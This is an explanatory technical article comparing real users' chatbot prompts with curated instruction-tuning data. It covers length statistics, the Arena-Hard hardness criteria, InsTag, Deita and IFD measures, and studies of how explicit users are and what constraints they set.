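# Prompts from real users and prompts in instruction-tuning datasets: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, creativity, and what the differences mean for training

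## What is being compared: instruction-tuning datasets and public chat logs

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text, using web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce another, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with a further stage of training called instruction tuning. They collect prompts (the text a user sends to the model), pair each with a response (the answer the model should give), and train the model to produce that response to the prompt.

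For several years, nearly all instruction-tuning prompts came from annotators, programs that assembled them from older datasets, or other language models, rather than from people who wanted an answer. Since 2023, researchers have also published chat logs, which record people's conversations with a deployed model for their own purposes. Prompts in curated datasets and chat logs differ in how specific, demanding, and original they are, and in the knowledge they require. How much these differences matter depends on a prompt's role in training.

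### What the prompt and the response each contribute

Take the prompt "Name a fruit that ripens after picking" and the response "Bananas ripen after picking." The model reads the prompt. The training program then goes through the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the response. The loss on this pair is

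L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T,

and training adjusts the model's parameters to make L smaller.

The sum covers only the response. The prompt appears after the bar as a condition, and the model is usually not penalized for failing to predict it. The model therefore learns to imitate the response, including its facts, tone, length and format, in the situation the prompt presents. The full set of prompts determines how often each situation comes up. A dataset made up of one-line factual questions contains no example of how to respond to a user who pastes in a cover letter and wants it less stiff.

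Developers can also train a model on logged conversations with the loss on the users' messages instead of the responses, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes. This produces a simulated user, which they can then use to train an assistant model. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the WildChat log, fine-tuned a Llama-2 model to predict both sides of the conversation.

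Prompts and responses serve different purposes, so a developer can keep a log's prompts and discard its responses. This is useful for older logs, whose responses often came from models that were weak even at the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) make this point about their own data in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Most of the conversations are with Vicuna, an early open model, but the prompts are still valuable because a better model can answer them again.

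### Curated datasets

The first large instruction-tuning datasets reused academic tasks. For FLAN, in 2021, Google researchers took 62 existing language-processing datasets and wrote about ten templates for each. A record in one of those datasets might hold two sentences and a label for whether the first implies the second. A template turns the sentences into a question with a fixed choice of answers, and the label becomes the response. This method takes little effort, and every prompt has a known correct answer. But the tasks reflect the interests of the researchers who built the datasets, such as film-review sentiment and reading comprehension, and some, like judging whether one sentence implies another, are rarely needed outside research.

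Other projects asked people to write prompts. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's 15,011 prompt-response pairs in the spring of 2023, covering a short list of task types such as brainstorming, summarisation and open question answering. For some types, the writer pasted a passage from Wikipedia into the prompt. In OpenAssistant, some 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. One person wrote a user's message, another replied as the assistant would, and others ranked the replies. These prompts often sound human, but the need behind them is mostly invented, because the writers were supplying prompts and had no particular use for the answers.

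The cheapest prompts are written by language models. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. A program shows a model eight tasks from the pool and asks for new ones, discards those too similar to existing tasks, adds the rest to the pool and repeats the cycle. The model also writes the responses. In 2023, Stanford University used a simplified version of this procedure with a stronger OpenAI model to produce Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 prompt-response pairs. UltraChat extends the idea to whole conversations, with one model playing the user and another answering. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, reports 1,468,352 dialogues averaging 3.8 rounds and 1,467 tokens, compared with a single round in each Alpaca pair.

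### Chat logs

ShareGPT was a website and browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. It was free to anyone with a ChatGPT account. Users chose to publish each conversation but did not separately agree to its use in research or training. Other people later scraped the links. ShareGPT has no single official release, and copies differ in how much their compilers removed. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a copy with 94,145 conversations.

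LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses, which academic researchers collected through their own website between April and August 2023. The site offered 25 models free and without registration. Visitors could talk to one model, give the same prompt to two models they chose, or enter Chatbot Arena, where two anonymous models answer side by side and the visitor votes for the better answer. All visitors had to consent by accepting the terms of use. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information. They kept offensive and unsafe conversations, labeled by an automatic moderation tool, so that others could study them, and deliberately left in repeated and low-quality prompts.

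The released text also has placeholders such as NAME_1 in place of names. This protects people but removes information that some prompts depend on. If a user asked for a speech in the style of a particular politician, or a comparison of two novelists, the released prompt no longer shows who was meant, so a reader cannot tell what a good response would be. Measurements of specificity based on this log will therefore somewhat understate how specific the original messages were.

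WildChat made the exchange with users more explicit, offering free access to two chatbots, without an account, to people who agreed to have their conversations collected and shared. It ran the chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of their models. One used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4, which OpenAI otherwise offered mainly to paying customers at the time. The first full release contains a million conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. WildChat used automatic tools to remove personal details and replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that lets researchers group conversations by probable user without seeing the address.

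They also published a version without toxic conversations, which many studies use. It holds 837,989 conversations, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. LMSYS-Chat-1M kept its unsafe material, so a gap between it and the filtered version in, say, the share of sexual fiction may come from the filtering rather than from what the two groups of users asked for.

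All three services attracted a particular set of users, including many developers and enthusiasts in the case of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Most prompts in a chat log come from people asking for things they want, but some are test questions or were submitted by scripts. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that scripts had probably submitted in batches, and they warn that the log may include questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models.

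### The later releases

Automated traffic in WildChat grew over time. WildChat-4.8M continues the collection to 31 July 2025, and its public version holds 3,199,860 conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) searched it for templates, which they define as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of the dataset, and the ten most common templates account for more than 15%. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a chatbot called Zexy for a group chat in the game Blockman Go. Evidently a developer had connected the free service to a product and was passing other people's messages through it. Another template, in 44,020 conversations, tells the model to generate synthetic data, so this log of real use also includes the production of training material. Nine of the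 ten most common templates surged after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson leave the later period out of their main analysis.

A researcher who wants fresh English prompts from the 3.2 million conversations ends up with far fewer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives the count at each step:

| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Public release of WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 |
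| Without exact duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Without those already in WildChat-1M | 2,110,103 |
| English only | 1,016,665 |
| Without formulaic first messages | 247,830 |

The last step drops any conversation whose first message contains a seven-word sequence that occurs more than 100 times in the corpus. This can also remove original requests, since a person may open with a common phrase like "I want you to act as a" and then ask for something nobody has asked for before. The final figure is better read as a cautious minimum than as the number of genuine requests.

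ShareChat, the newest of the large logs, applies ShareGPT's method to several products. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for public share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, retrieved 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, and removed personal information with automatic tools. The users had made the links public themselves and did not know the conversations would become part of a dataset, so the prospect of research cannot have changed what they typed. But people share the conversations they are happy to show. The release has since changed in size. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports 129,584 conversations in a language-filtered version downloaded in August 2026, of which 94,086 come from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude.

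### How long the prompts are

Length is the easiest property to count, and papers on these datasets routinely report it. The WildChat paper compared the average number of tokens per user turn across six datasets, and Yan and colleagues later extended the comparison to newer releases. All the counts use Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens for that model, and include every message a user sent, including follow-ups.

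| Dataset | Origin of the prompts | User tokens per turn (mean) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | written by a model | 20 | 15 |
| OpenAssistant | written by volunteers | 33 | 70 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | chat log | 70 | 143 |
| ShareGPT | chat log | 94 | 626 |
| Dolly | written by employees | 110 | 261 |
| WildChat, first release | chat log | 296 | about 1,600 |
| ShareChat | chat log | 135 | 1,821 |
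| WildChat-4.8M | chat log | 1,993 | 8,800 |

On average, real users write fifteen times as much as Alpaca's model did, or a hundred times as much in the latest WildChat, but the standard deviations in the table's last column suggest that these averages don't describe a typical message. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. No message can be shorter than zero tokens, so when the standard deviation is more than five times the mean, most messages must be shorter than the mean, and a few enormous ones pull it up.

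In an invented set of 100 messages, 98 have 66 tokens each and two have 11,560. The mean is 296 tokens and the standard deviation is about 1,609, which matches the first WildChat release almost exactly, yet no message is anywhere near 296 tokens long. WildChat's real distribution is smoother, but the published mean and standard deviation aren't enough to distinguish it from this one.

The median, which half of all messages fall below, describes a typical message better than the mean. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of whether people can be recognised by how they write to chatbots, drew 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users and found a median of 98 characters. At roughly four characters per English token, that is about 25 tokens, close to Alpaca's mean of 20. The sample is not representative of WildChat. Its mean of 187 characters, or about 47 tokens, is so far below WildChat's overall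 mean of 296 tokens that it must contain few of the very long messages. Still, it shows that many real prompts are about as short as synthetic ones. WildChat differs clearly from Alpaca in its long tail of pasted documents, code and templates.

Average prompt length depends on more than the user's effort. Dolly's mean is probably high because of the Wikipedia passages in its prompts. Llama 2's tokenizer splits Russian or Chinese into many more tokens than English, which inflates the counts for multilingual logs relative to an English-only dataset like Alpaca. Length also varies by product. Within ShareChat, messages to Perplexity, which works as a search engine, average 33 tokens, against 142 for ChatGPT. *Search Arena* (2025), which presents 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web, reports that WildChat prompts are about ten times as long on average as its own. That gap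 between two sets of real users' prompts is nearly as wide as the one between the first WildChat release and Alpaca.

Length doesn't measure the more interesting properties of a prompt, such as its specificity and difficulty. A user who pastes in a 3,000-word article and adds "summarise this" has sent a long prompt, but it doesn't specify how long the summary should be or who will read it, and any current model can handle the task. "Write a haiku about rain without the letter e" is only nine words long, yet it specifies the form, the subject and a constraint that anyone can check. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes, using only topology" is about as short, and few people could do it unaided. To measure these properties, a person or a model has to read the prompts and judge what each one requires.

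## How the properties of a prompt are measured

A million prompts are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model assess them. One scheme, from Chatbot Arena, covers specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, creativity and three other properties. Its designers wanted prompts for testing chatbots, and this affects which prompts score highly.

### Seven yes-or-no questions

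In April 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, wanted a cheap automatic test that would rank models in the same order as the site's voters. It had 200,000 prompts from the site to choose from, but many couldn't show which model was better. Every chatbot gives an acceptable answer to "hi", for example. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes the group's method, called Arena-Hard, and sets out seven criteria for finding better prompts. A month later, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) applied the criteria to more than a million prompts. The full Arena-Hard paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), words most of them more strictly.

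| Criterion | A prompt meets it, in the two posts, if it… | A prompt meets it, in the paper, if it… |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | asks for a specific output | asks for a specific, well-defined output and leaves no ambiguity |
| Domain knowledge | covers one or more domains | tests the model's mastery of a domain |
| Complexity | has several levels of reasoning, components or variables | has several components, variables or levels of depth |
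| Problem-solving | directly involves active problem-solving | requires the model to define a problem and work out a solution, beyond reciting facts |
| Creativity | involves some creativity | requires a creative approach or solution |
| Technical accuracy | requires technical accuracy | requires a high degree of accuracy and precision |
| Real-world application | relates to real-world applications | relates to real-world applications |

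The LLM annotator, a language model used to label prompts, receives the questions and one prompt. It goes through the criteria in turn, explains its view on each, and ends with a list of the ones the prompt meets. Each counts for one point:

hardness score = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₇, where cᵢ is 1 if the prompt meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't.

Chatbot Arena's Hard Prompts category consists of prompts with six or seven points, about a fifth of the total. To build the test, the researchers also grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics by similarity of meaning. They dropped topics with a low average score and drew two high-scoring prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics, for a total of 500.

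The annotator sees only the prompt and never checks whether any model can handle it, so the hardness score doesn't measure how likely a given model is to fail. A prompt keeps its score when better models arrive, even though it may no longer be difficult for them.

The change in wording matters most for specificity. "Write a cover letter for a marketing job" passes under the posts' question because a cover letter is a specific output, but it should fail under the paper's because the user hasn't given the employer, the applicant's experience or the length. Taken literally, the paper's stricter wording excludes nearly everything people ask for outside mathematics and factual questions. The result therefore depends on how much ambiguity the annotator allows, which may differ from one model to another. A figure for the share of "specific" prompts means little unless the reader knows both the wording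 and the annotator used.

### What the labels look like

The Hard Prompts post gives ten examples with their labels, shortened here:

| Prompt | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | none | 0 |
| "what is cake" | real-world | 1 |
| How to pick up a girl | creativity, real-world | 2 |
| Ten sentences that end with the word "apple" | specificity, creativity, real-world | 3 |
| The start of a story about a man with an iPhone in 1930s America | specificity, creativity, real-world | 3 |
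| A home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce, with exact amounts | all but creativity | 6 |
| The integral of exp(−x²) from −∞ to +∞, step by step | all but creativity | 6 |
| Graphics code for crossing waves of colored particles | all but creativity | 6 |
| How to send a home server's email through a second internet connection | all but creativity | 6 |
| A Python script for "the foobar problem" whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | all | 7 |

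The ranking makes sense at the extremes. The email question is several paragraphs long, describes what the user has already tried, and would take a network engineer some thought, so it clearly demands more than "what is cake".

None of the examples scores 4 or 5. Domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy appear together in the last five prompts and in none of the first five, so in this small set, four of the seven criteria in effect measure only whether the prompt is technical. A prompt can also meet some of these four criteria without the others. In the Arena-Hard paper, "Who was the president of the US in 1975" gets four points, for specificity, domain knowledge, technical accuracy and real-world application. That is one more than the story about the iPhone gets, although any chatbot can answer the question.

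Adding the points with equal weight also limits the scores of creative requests. A request for fiction that needs neither specialist knowledge nor technical accuracy can score at most 5, however intricate the plot or form, so it can't enter the Hard Prompts category. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favor technical subjects. This may be acceptable for choosing test prompts, but a log with a lot of fiction can have a low average score even if its users ask for difficult things.

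Several labels are doubtful. The annotator marked the integral as a real-world application. Its value, √π, has uses, such as in working with the normal distribution, but the user asks only for the derivation. The label fits the request for ten sentences ending in "apple" even less well. Only "hello" did not receive it, and in a larger sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to 87.9%. A criterion that nearly every prompt meets adds a point to nearly every score, so it does little to distinguish prompts.

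The highest-scoring example refers to a "foobar" problem, but there is no standard problem by that name. Programmers use "foobar" as a placeholder, and the user probably meant FizzBuzz, a common beginner's exercise. The annotator therefore marked the prompt as specific even though it doesn't identify the task, which would be a clear mistake under the paper's wording. Similarly, one of the paper's own examples, a request to count the faces in each frame of a video and display the number, gets all seven points, including creativity, though the method is routine and the user doesn't say where on the screen the number should go.

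An easy prompt can also get credit for complexity and problem-solving. One of the paper's examples describes a 50,000 kg airplane that moves at 60 m/s and accelerates at 5 m/s² over 600 meters, and asks for its final speed and the force on it. Both answers come from school formulas. The speed is √(60² + 2 × 5 × 600), or about 98 m/s, and the force is 50,000 × 5 = 250,000 newtons. The prompt scores 6, the same as the email question.

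### How far to trust the labels

Li and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo, their main annotator, on 200 prompts that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also labeled, treating the majority answer of those three models as correct. Its labels matched the majority 85.6% of the time. This figure presumably counts the 1,400 separate yes-or-no labels, of which about 1,198 matched, since no whole number of prompts out of 200 gives 85.6%.

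That leaves an average of one disagreement per prompt. A single changed label can decide whether a prompt near the cutoff of 6 counts as hard. The agreement is also less impressive because some answers are much more common than others. An annotator that always gave the more common answer to each question would match about 68% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels for the 75,000 prompts.

The check also involved no human labels, so it is unknown how people would label the same 200 prompts. It shows that four models of the period gave similar answers to the questions, but they could share a mistake. If all of them applied the "real-world application" label to too many prompts, their agreement would be high even though some of those labels were wrong.

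Random mistakes affect the average of a large dataset less than the score of a single prompt, because some raise scores and others lower them. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, and they most affect comparisons between datasets. For example, if the annotator tends to mark any prompt containing code as complex, a log with many prompts from programmers will look more demanding than it is.

### What the scores predict

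The better evidence for the hardness score comes from how models answer the prompts. Li and colleagues drew 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and had GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, a weaker open model, answer them. GPT-4-Turbo compared the responses, acting as an LLM judge. GPT-4's advantage grew with the score, as did Claude 3 Sonnet's over the smaller Haiku and Mistral Large's over Mixtral. So the score tracks something about the prompts that affects how models perform, even if individual labels are wrong.

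The researchers then tried the whole procedure on WildChat. From 150,000 prompts they found 185 high-scoring topics, kept the best 125, and drew two prompts from each. They compared these 250 with 250 random WildChat prompts, using the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human voters as the reference.

Their main measure, confidence agreement, covers each pair of models that the human votes clearly separate. The test scores +1 if it clearly ranks the two models in the same order as the votes, −1 if it clearly ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if it doesn't clearly separate them. The researchers count two models as clearly separated when their likely ranges of scores, estimated by repeatedly resampling the results, don't overlap. The average over all pairs was 88.6% for the selected prompts and 36.4% for the random ones.

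The paper's percentages are consistent with a comparison of ten models, which form 45 pairs, 44 of them clearly separated by the human votes. If so, with the selected prompts, 39 pairs came out in the right order and none in the wrong order. With the random prompts, 25 came out right and nine came out confidently wrong, for a net score of 16 out of 44. But ten models is a small test. The gap was narrower in a test with 20 models and prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the 500 selected prompts scored 84.2% and two random samples of 500 scored 57.5% and 66.1%.

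The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the hardness score, because some of the gain may come from the spread of topics. The selected prompts are drawn evenly from many topics, while a random sample has about the same share of greetings and near-copies as the log. The choice of annotator seems to matter less. Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced a similar improvement and cost about $45 for 200,000 prompts, compared with $500 for GPT-4-Turbo.

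These results show that high-scoring prompts are good for ranking models, which is what Li and colleagues intended. The annotator's instructions begin with the question of how well a prompt can "assess the capabilities of advanced AI assistants". The same prompts aren't necessarily good for training. A prompt is useful for ranking if stronger and weaker models answer it differently, but its usefulness for training depends on what a model learns from the response paired with it, and the hardness score doesn't take that response into account.

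A prompt's value for testing models can easily differ from its value for training them. The email question may separate two models very well because the weaker one gives instructions that don't work. If a developer has the weaker model write the training responses, the trained model learns to give those same instructions. Two competent chatbots might do about equally well on "How to pick up a girl", so it scores low and makes a poor test, but a developer may still want to train on examples of a tactful answer. Later work on training datasets supports this caution. *OpenDataArena* (2025) found that prompt complexity alone poorly predicts how well the trained models do.

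### Counting tags and ranking rewrites

Researchers who study training data have their own measures, mostly of complexity. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts the intentions in a prompt by asking ChatGPT to tag everything the user wants, without a fixed list of tags. If a user asks for code, specifies the output format and says how to handle errors, each request can get its own tag.

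Free tagging produces a mess of near-synonyms, such as "information request" and "request for more information". The first pass gave more than 100,000 different tags. Lu and colleagues dropped any that appeared fewer than 20 times, merged different spellings and then similar meanings, and ended with 6,587. They also combined tags that almost always appear together. The complexity of a dataset D is then the average number of tags per prompt:

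complexity(D) = (1/|D|) Σ |T(q)|, summed over the prompts q in D,

where |D| is the number of prompts and |T(q)| is the number of tags on prompt q. The share of all known tags that occur in a dataset serves as a separate measure of its variety.

Lu and colleagues had people check only 40 cases, in which a majority of three annotators found no errors. GPT-4 reviewed 4,000 cases and judged that 96.1% of the prompts it checked had only correct tags and that 86.6% of the tags it checked kept the same meaning across prompts. Neither check covers tags that ChatGPT should have assigned but didn't. Lu and colleagues suspect that such omissions make the counts less accurate, and each omission directly lowers the complexity score.

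A tag count also reflects how many parts a prompt has, and is a poor measure of how deep any of them goes. A request to prove that there are infinitely many primes using only topology might get two or three tags, while a request for a packing list, a budget and a restaurant booking email would get at least as many. Researchers still use the count. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025), for example, relies on it to track whether a program is making prompts more complex.

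Another option is to ask a model for a score directly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that this works badly, because ChatGPT gives similar scores to very different prompts. Their own scorer, part of a project called Deita, relies on comparisons instead. They built it in four steps:

1. Take 2,000 of Alpaca's model-written prompts.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times in succession. Each rewrite should make the task harder by adding a constraint, going deeper, replacing general ideas with specific ones, or requiring more steps of reasoning.
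3. Show ChatGPT all six versions together and have it rank them and score each from 1 to 5, or 6 if the task is too complex for it to answer.
4. Train a small model, LLaMA-7B, to predict these scores from the prompt alone, so that it can score any other prompt cheaply.

ChatGPT distinguishes versions of a prompt better when it compares them side by side. It gave four versions of a request to rate a pizzeria 4, 8, 8 and 8 when it scored them individually, but 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it ranked them.

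It is less clear that the ranking measures complexity. One of the original prompts is "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals." A later version, which scores 2, mentions dogs, cats, birds and reptiles. The next replaces these with "canines, felines, avians, or cold-blooded creatures" and scores 4, although the task is the same. The most ornate version adds a suggestion to include personal memories and scores 6, the score for tasks that ChatGPT supposedly can't answer. A model trained on such scores may learn to recognize elaborate vocabulary as much as difficult tasks. Chatbot users rarely write this way and language models often do, so the scorer could overstate the complexity of synthetic prompts relative to real ones.

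The scores also come from rankings within families, each made up of an original prompt and its rewrites. The original tends to get a low score because its rewrites are longer and more detailed, whether it asks for a birthday wish or a proof. ChatGPT never ranks prompts from different families against each other, so how well the trained scorer compares them depends on what it learns from thousands of separate rankings.

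### Comparing losses with and without the prompt

A third measure needs no annotator. Instruction-Following Difficulty, or IFD, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Quantity to Quality*, compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the prompt. It uses the same loss as instruction tuning. For a prompt x and a response y,

IFD(x, y) = L(y | x) / L(y),

where L(y | x) is the average loss per token when the model has read the prompt, and L(y) is the average loss when it sees only the response. A ratio near 0 means that the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 means that it barely helps. Above 1 it actually makes prediction worse, and Li, Zhang and colleagues discard such pairs on the assumption that the prompt and response don't belong together.

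They publish the losses for five pairs from Alpaca:

| Prompt | Response | Loss without prompt | Loss with prompt | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a famous quote from *Pride and Prejudice* | the novel's opening line | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| Name the emotion in a tweet: "I'm so frustrated right now!!" | "Frustration" | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 |
| Summarize a conversation about car maintenance | a paragraph | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 |
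| Write a poem about a struggle against an unseen force | a poem of several verses | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 |
| Briefly describe the coronavirus | a paragraph | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 |

(The paper prints an IFD of 0.928 for the poem, but the two losses give 0.84.)

With no prompt, nothing suggests that the text should be "Frustration", and the model gives its tokens an average probability of about 0.1%. With the tweet in the prompt, this rises to about 55%. The prompt helps less with the coronavirus paragraph because the paragraph's first word reveals the topic. After that word, the model can predict the familiar facts almost as well without the prompt as with it.

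Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret a high IFD as a sign that the model has trouble following the prompt and can learn from the pair. The coronavirus example doesn't fit this interpretation well, because describing a well-known virus is easy. Its ratio is high mainly because the response introduces its own subject. The poem's ratio is high because thousands of different poems would satisfy the request, and the prompt doesn't determine which one follows. In Alpaca, requests to write or generate a story are the most common kind in the top 5% by IFD, while requests to rewrite or edit a sentence are the most common in the bottom 5%. So a high IFD often indicates that a prompt is open-ended, which is closer to being unspecific than to being difficult.

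*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high IFD as a sign that the prompt is ambiguous or unhelpful. ChatGPT's ratings in the original paper offer some support for both interpretations. It rated prompts from the top 5% as more complex and requiring more knowledge than those from the bottom 5%, but also as less clear.

The disagreement affects current work. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting a set of prompts to improve them raised their average IFD from 0.642 to 0.682, and concludes that the tasks hadn't become easier. Under the other interpretation, the same rise would suggest that the new prompts give less information about the expected response. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, uses IFD to discard pairs that score 1 or more, so it doesn't depend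 on what a high value below 1 means.

IFD also depends on the model that computes it. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000 examples to give it some practice with instructions. Later projects often use the much smaller GPT-2 to save computing time. If a model has memorized a text, the prompt improves its predictions only a little, or a great deal if the prompt identifies the text, as with the line from *Pride and Prejudice*.

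### One prompt, several verdicts

The measures can disagree widely about a single prompt, such as the birthday wish for an animal lover. The first two results below come from Liu and colleagues, and the others are estimates based on each measure's results for similar prompts.

| Measure | Result for the birthday wish | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's direct score | 8 out of 10 | ChatGPT scores most prompts alike |
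| ChatGPT's score in a ranking | 1, the lowest score | the five rewrites are longer and more elaborate |
| Hardness score | about 3 out of 7 | specificity, creativity and real-world application, as for the iPhone story |
| InsTag | one or two tags | there is a single task |
| IFD | low or high | the response |

Two possible responses to the same prompt help explain the last row. The first is "Happy birthday! I hope your day is full of furry friends." Most of these words are easy to predict from a request for a birthday wish involving animals, so the IFD is fairly low. The second is a 300-word comic poem narrated by a jealous parrot. The prompt does little to help the model predict the parrot or the jokes, and after a few lines most of the useful context comes from the poem itself. The IFD is therefore high, although the user's request is the same.

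For this reason, IFD is a poor tool for comparing real prompts with curated ones. A difference between WildChat and Dolly could come from the responses, since ChatGPT wrote WildChat's and Databricks employees wrote Dolly's. To use IFD fairly, a researcher would have to discard both sets of responses and have one model answer all the prompts. The hardness score and the tag count avoid this problem because they depend only on the prompt, but the researcher must use the same annotator and the same wording for both datasets. Otherwise an apparent difference between real users and dataset writers may only reflect a difference in wording, such as "a specific output" for one dataset and "without leaving any ambiguity" for the other.

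## Specificity: how much users spell out

A user can make a prompt specific in three ways: by naming the action the model should perform, by stating constraints on the response, or by supplying context. Context includes both the material to work on and the circumstances that decide what a good answer would be. The Arena-Hard criterion, which asks whether a prompt requests a specific output, merges all three, but many prompts have one and lack the others. Three invented examples illustrate this:

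| Prompt | Action | Constraints | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" | named | none beyond the genre | the occasion |
| Forty lines of Python error messages and no question | missing | none | plenty |
| A 300-word template for blog posts that fixes the title, headings, length, keywords and tone, with "running shoes" as the topic | named | many | the topic |

Which of the three prompts is most specific depends on how we define specificity. The first request is clear, but a good toast also needs the couple's names, a story or two, and some idea of whether the grandparents mind jokes. The error messages contain no instruction, but any programmer would guess the sender wants to know what went wrong and how to fix it. The template looks the most specific, and a program could check most of its rules, but it leaves out who will read the post and which shoes to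 recommend.

### Naming the action

In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) measured how often users name the action they want the model to perform. They drew 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025 from the ChatGPT part of ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. Language models labeled the prompts, and the two linguists checked and corrected the labels. A task request counted as explicit if it named the action, as in "summarize this article", and as implicit if the model had to infer it, as in "below is my essay". They excluded questions that only seek information from this count, since these have no separate action to name.

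The share of explicit prompts fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. Over the same period, prompts made up entirely of pasted material rose from 38 to 75 per thousand, and sentence fragments rose from 42 to 89 per thousand. Someone who would once have typed "translate this to English" may now type only "to English".

More than half of the sampled prompts continue a conversation, however: 538 in 2023 and 583 in 2025. "Do the same for the rest" doesn't name a task, but after the earlier messages it is clear enough. Šekrst and Karlić therefore also give the results by position:

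| Requests for a task | Explicit in 2023 | Explicit in 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First messages | 200 of 296 (67.6%) | 139 of 251 (55.4%) | −12.2 |
| Later messages | 216 of 365 (59.2%) | 185 of 424 (43.6%) | −15.5 |
| All | 416 of 661 (62.9%) | 324 of 675 (48.0%) | −14.9 |

They attribute part of the overall change to the later messages, but almost all of the drop happened within each group. If later messages had become more common but both groups had kept their 2023 rates, the overall share would have fallen only from 62.9% to 62.3%.

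The first-message figures are better for comparison with curated datasets, where most prompts also open a conversation. They show a somewhat smaller drop, and most first messages still named the action in 2025. The figures come from a few hundred prompts per year, so with sampling error alone, the true drop could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points.

Individual users may not have changed their habits. ChatGPT gained many users between the two years, and the new users may write differently. Šekrst and Karlić describe the writers as non-professional, but they infer this because ordinary people share conversations, not from information about each user. In a preliminary look at prompts from Reddit communities that discuss prompting, they found the opposite trend, toward more explicit requests.

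### Constraints in real prompts

*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies constraints in the first messages of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers removed toxic prompts, coding tasks and anything not in English. They then used Llama-3.1-405B to classify whether each remaining prompt asked for text that had to meet constraints, and kept the 10% classified with the highest confidence. GPT-4o split these prompts into separate constraints. The second version of the dataset, from October 2025, has 7,523 prompts and 24,731 different constraints, or about 3.3 per prompt.

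One user, for example, asked for a 100-word summary explaining computer science to a high school student. GPT-4o extracted a constraint on length and another on style. Lior and colleagues sort the constraints into eight types, shown here with invented examples:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Include or avoid | "Mention the 2008 crisis" |
| Focus or emphasis | "Concentrate on the costs" |
| Style and tone | "Keep it friendly" |
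| Format and structure | "Put it in a table" |
| Length | "No more than 200 words" |
| Persona and role | "Answer as a tax lawyer" |
| Ensure quality | "Make sure it's accurate" |
| Editing | "Fix the grammar but keep my wording" |

The most common constraints are the two types that concern content, "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis". Editing constraints are the rarest. The types also differ in how much they narrow the response. "No more than 200 words" rules out most possible answers, while "make sure it's accurate" counts as a constraint even though the model should already assume it.

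Researchers had earlier built several tests of the same ability by writing or generating the prompts themselves. Lior and colleagues compare their dataset with three of them:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | What checks the response | Prompts | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | synthetic | a program | 541 | not given |
| FollowBench | crowd workers and models | a model or a program | 1,852 | not given |
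| InFoBench | crowd workers | a model or a program | 500 | 2,217 |
| WildIFEval | real users | a model | 7,523 | 24,731 |

InFoBench has about 4.4 constraints per prompt, a third more than WildIFEval, even though WildIFEval keeps only the most clearly constrained tenth of its source. The gap is only suggestive, because the two projects split prompts into constraints differently and WildIFEval drops the rare prompts with more than eight. Still, it fits with how people build such tests, since researchers who want to know whether a model can handle several constraints at once have a reason to pack them in that users don't have.

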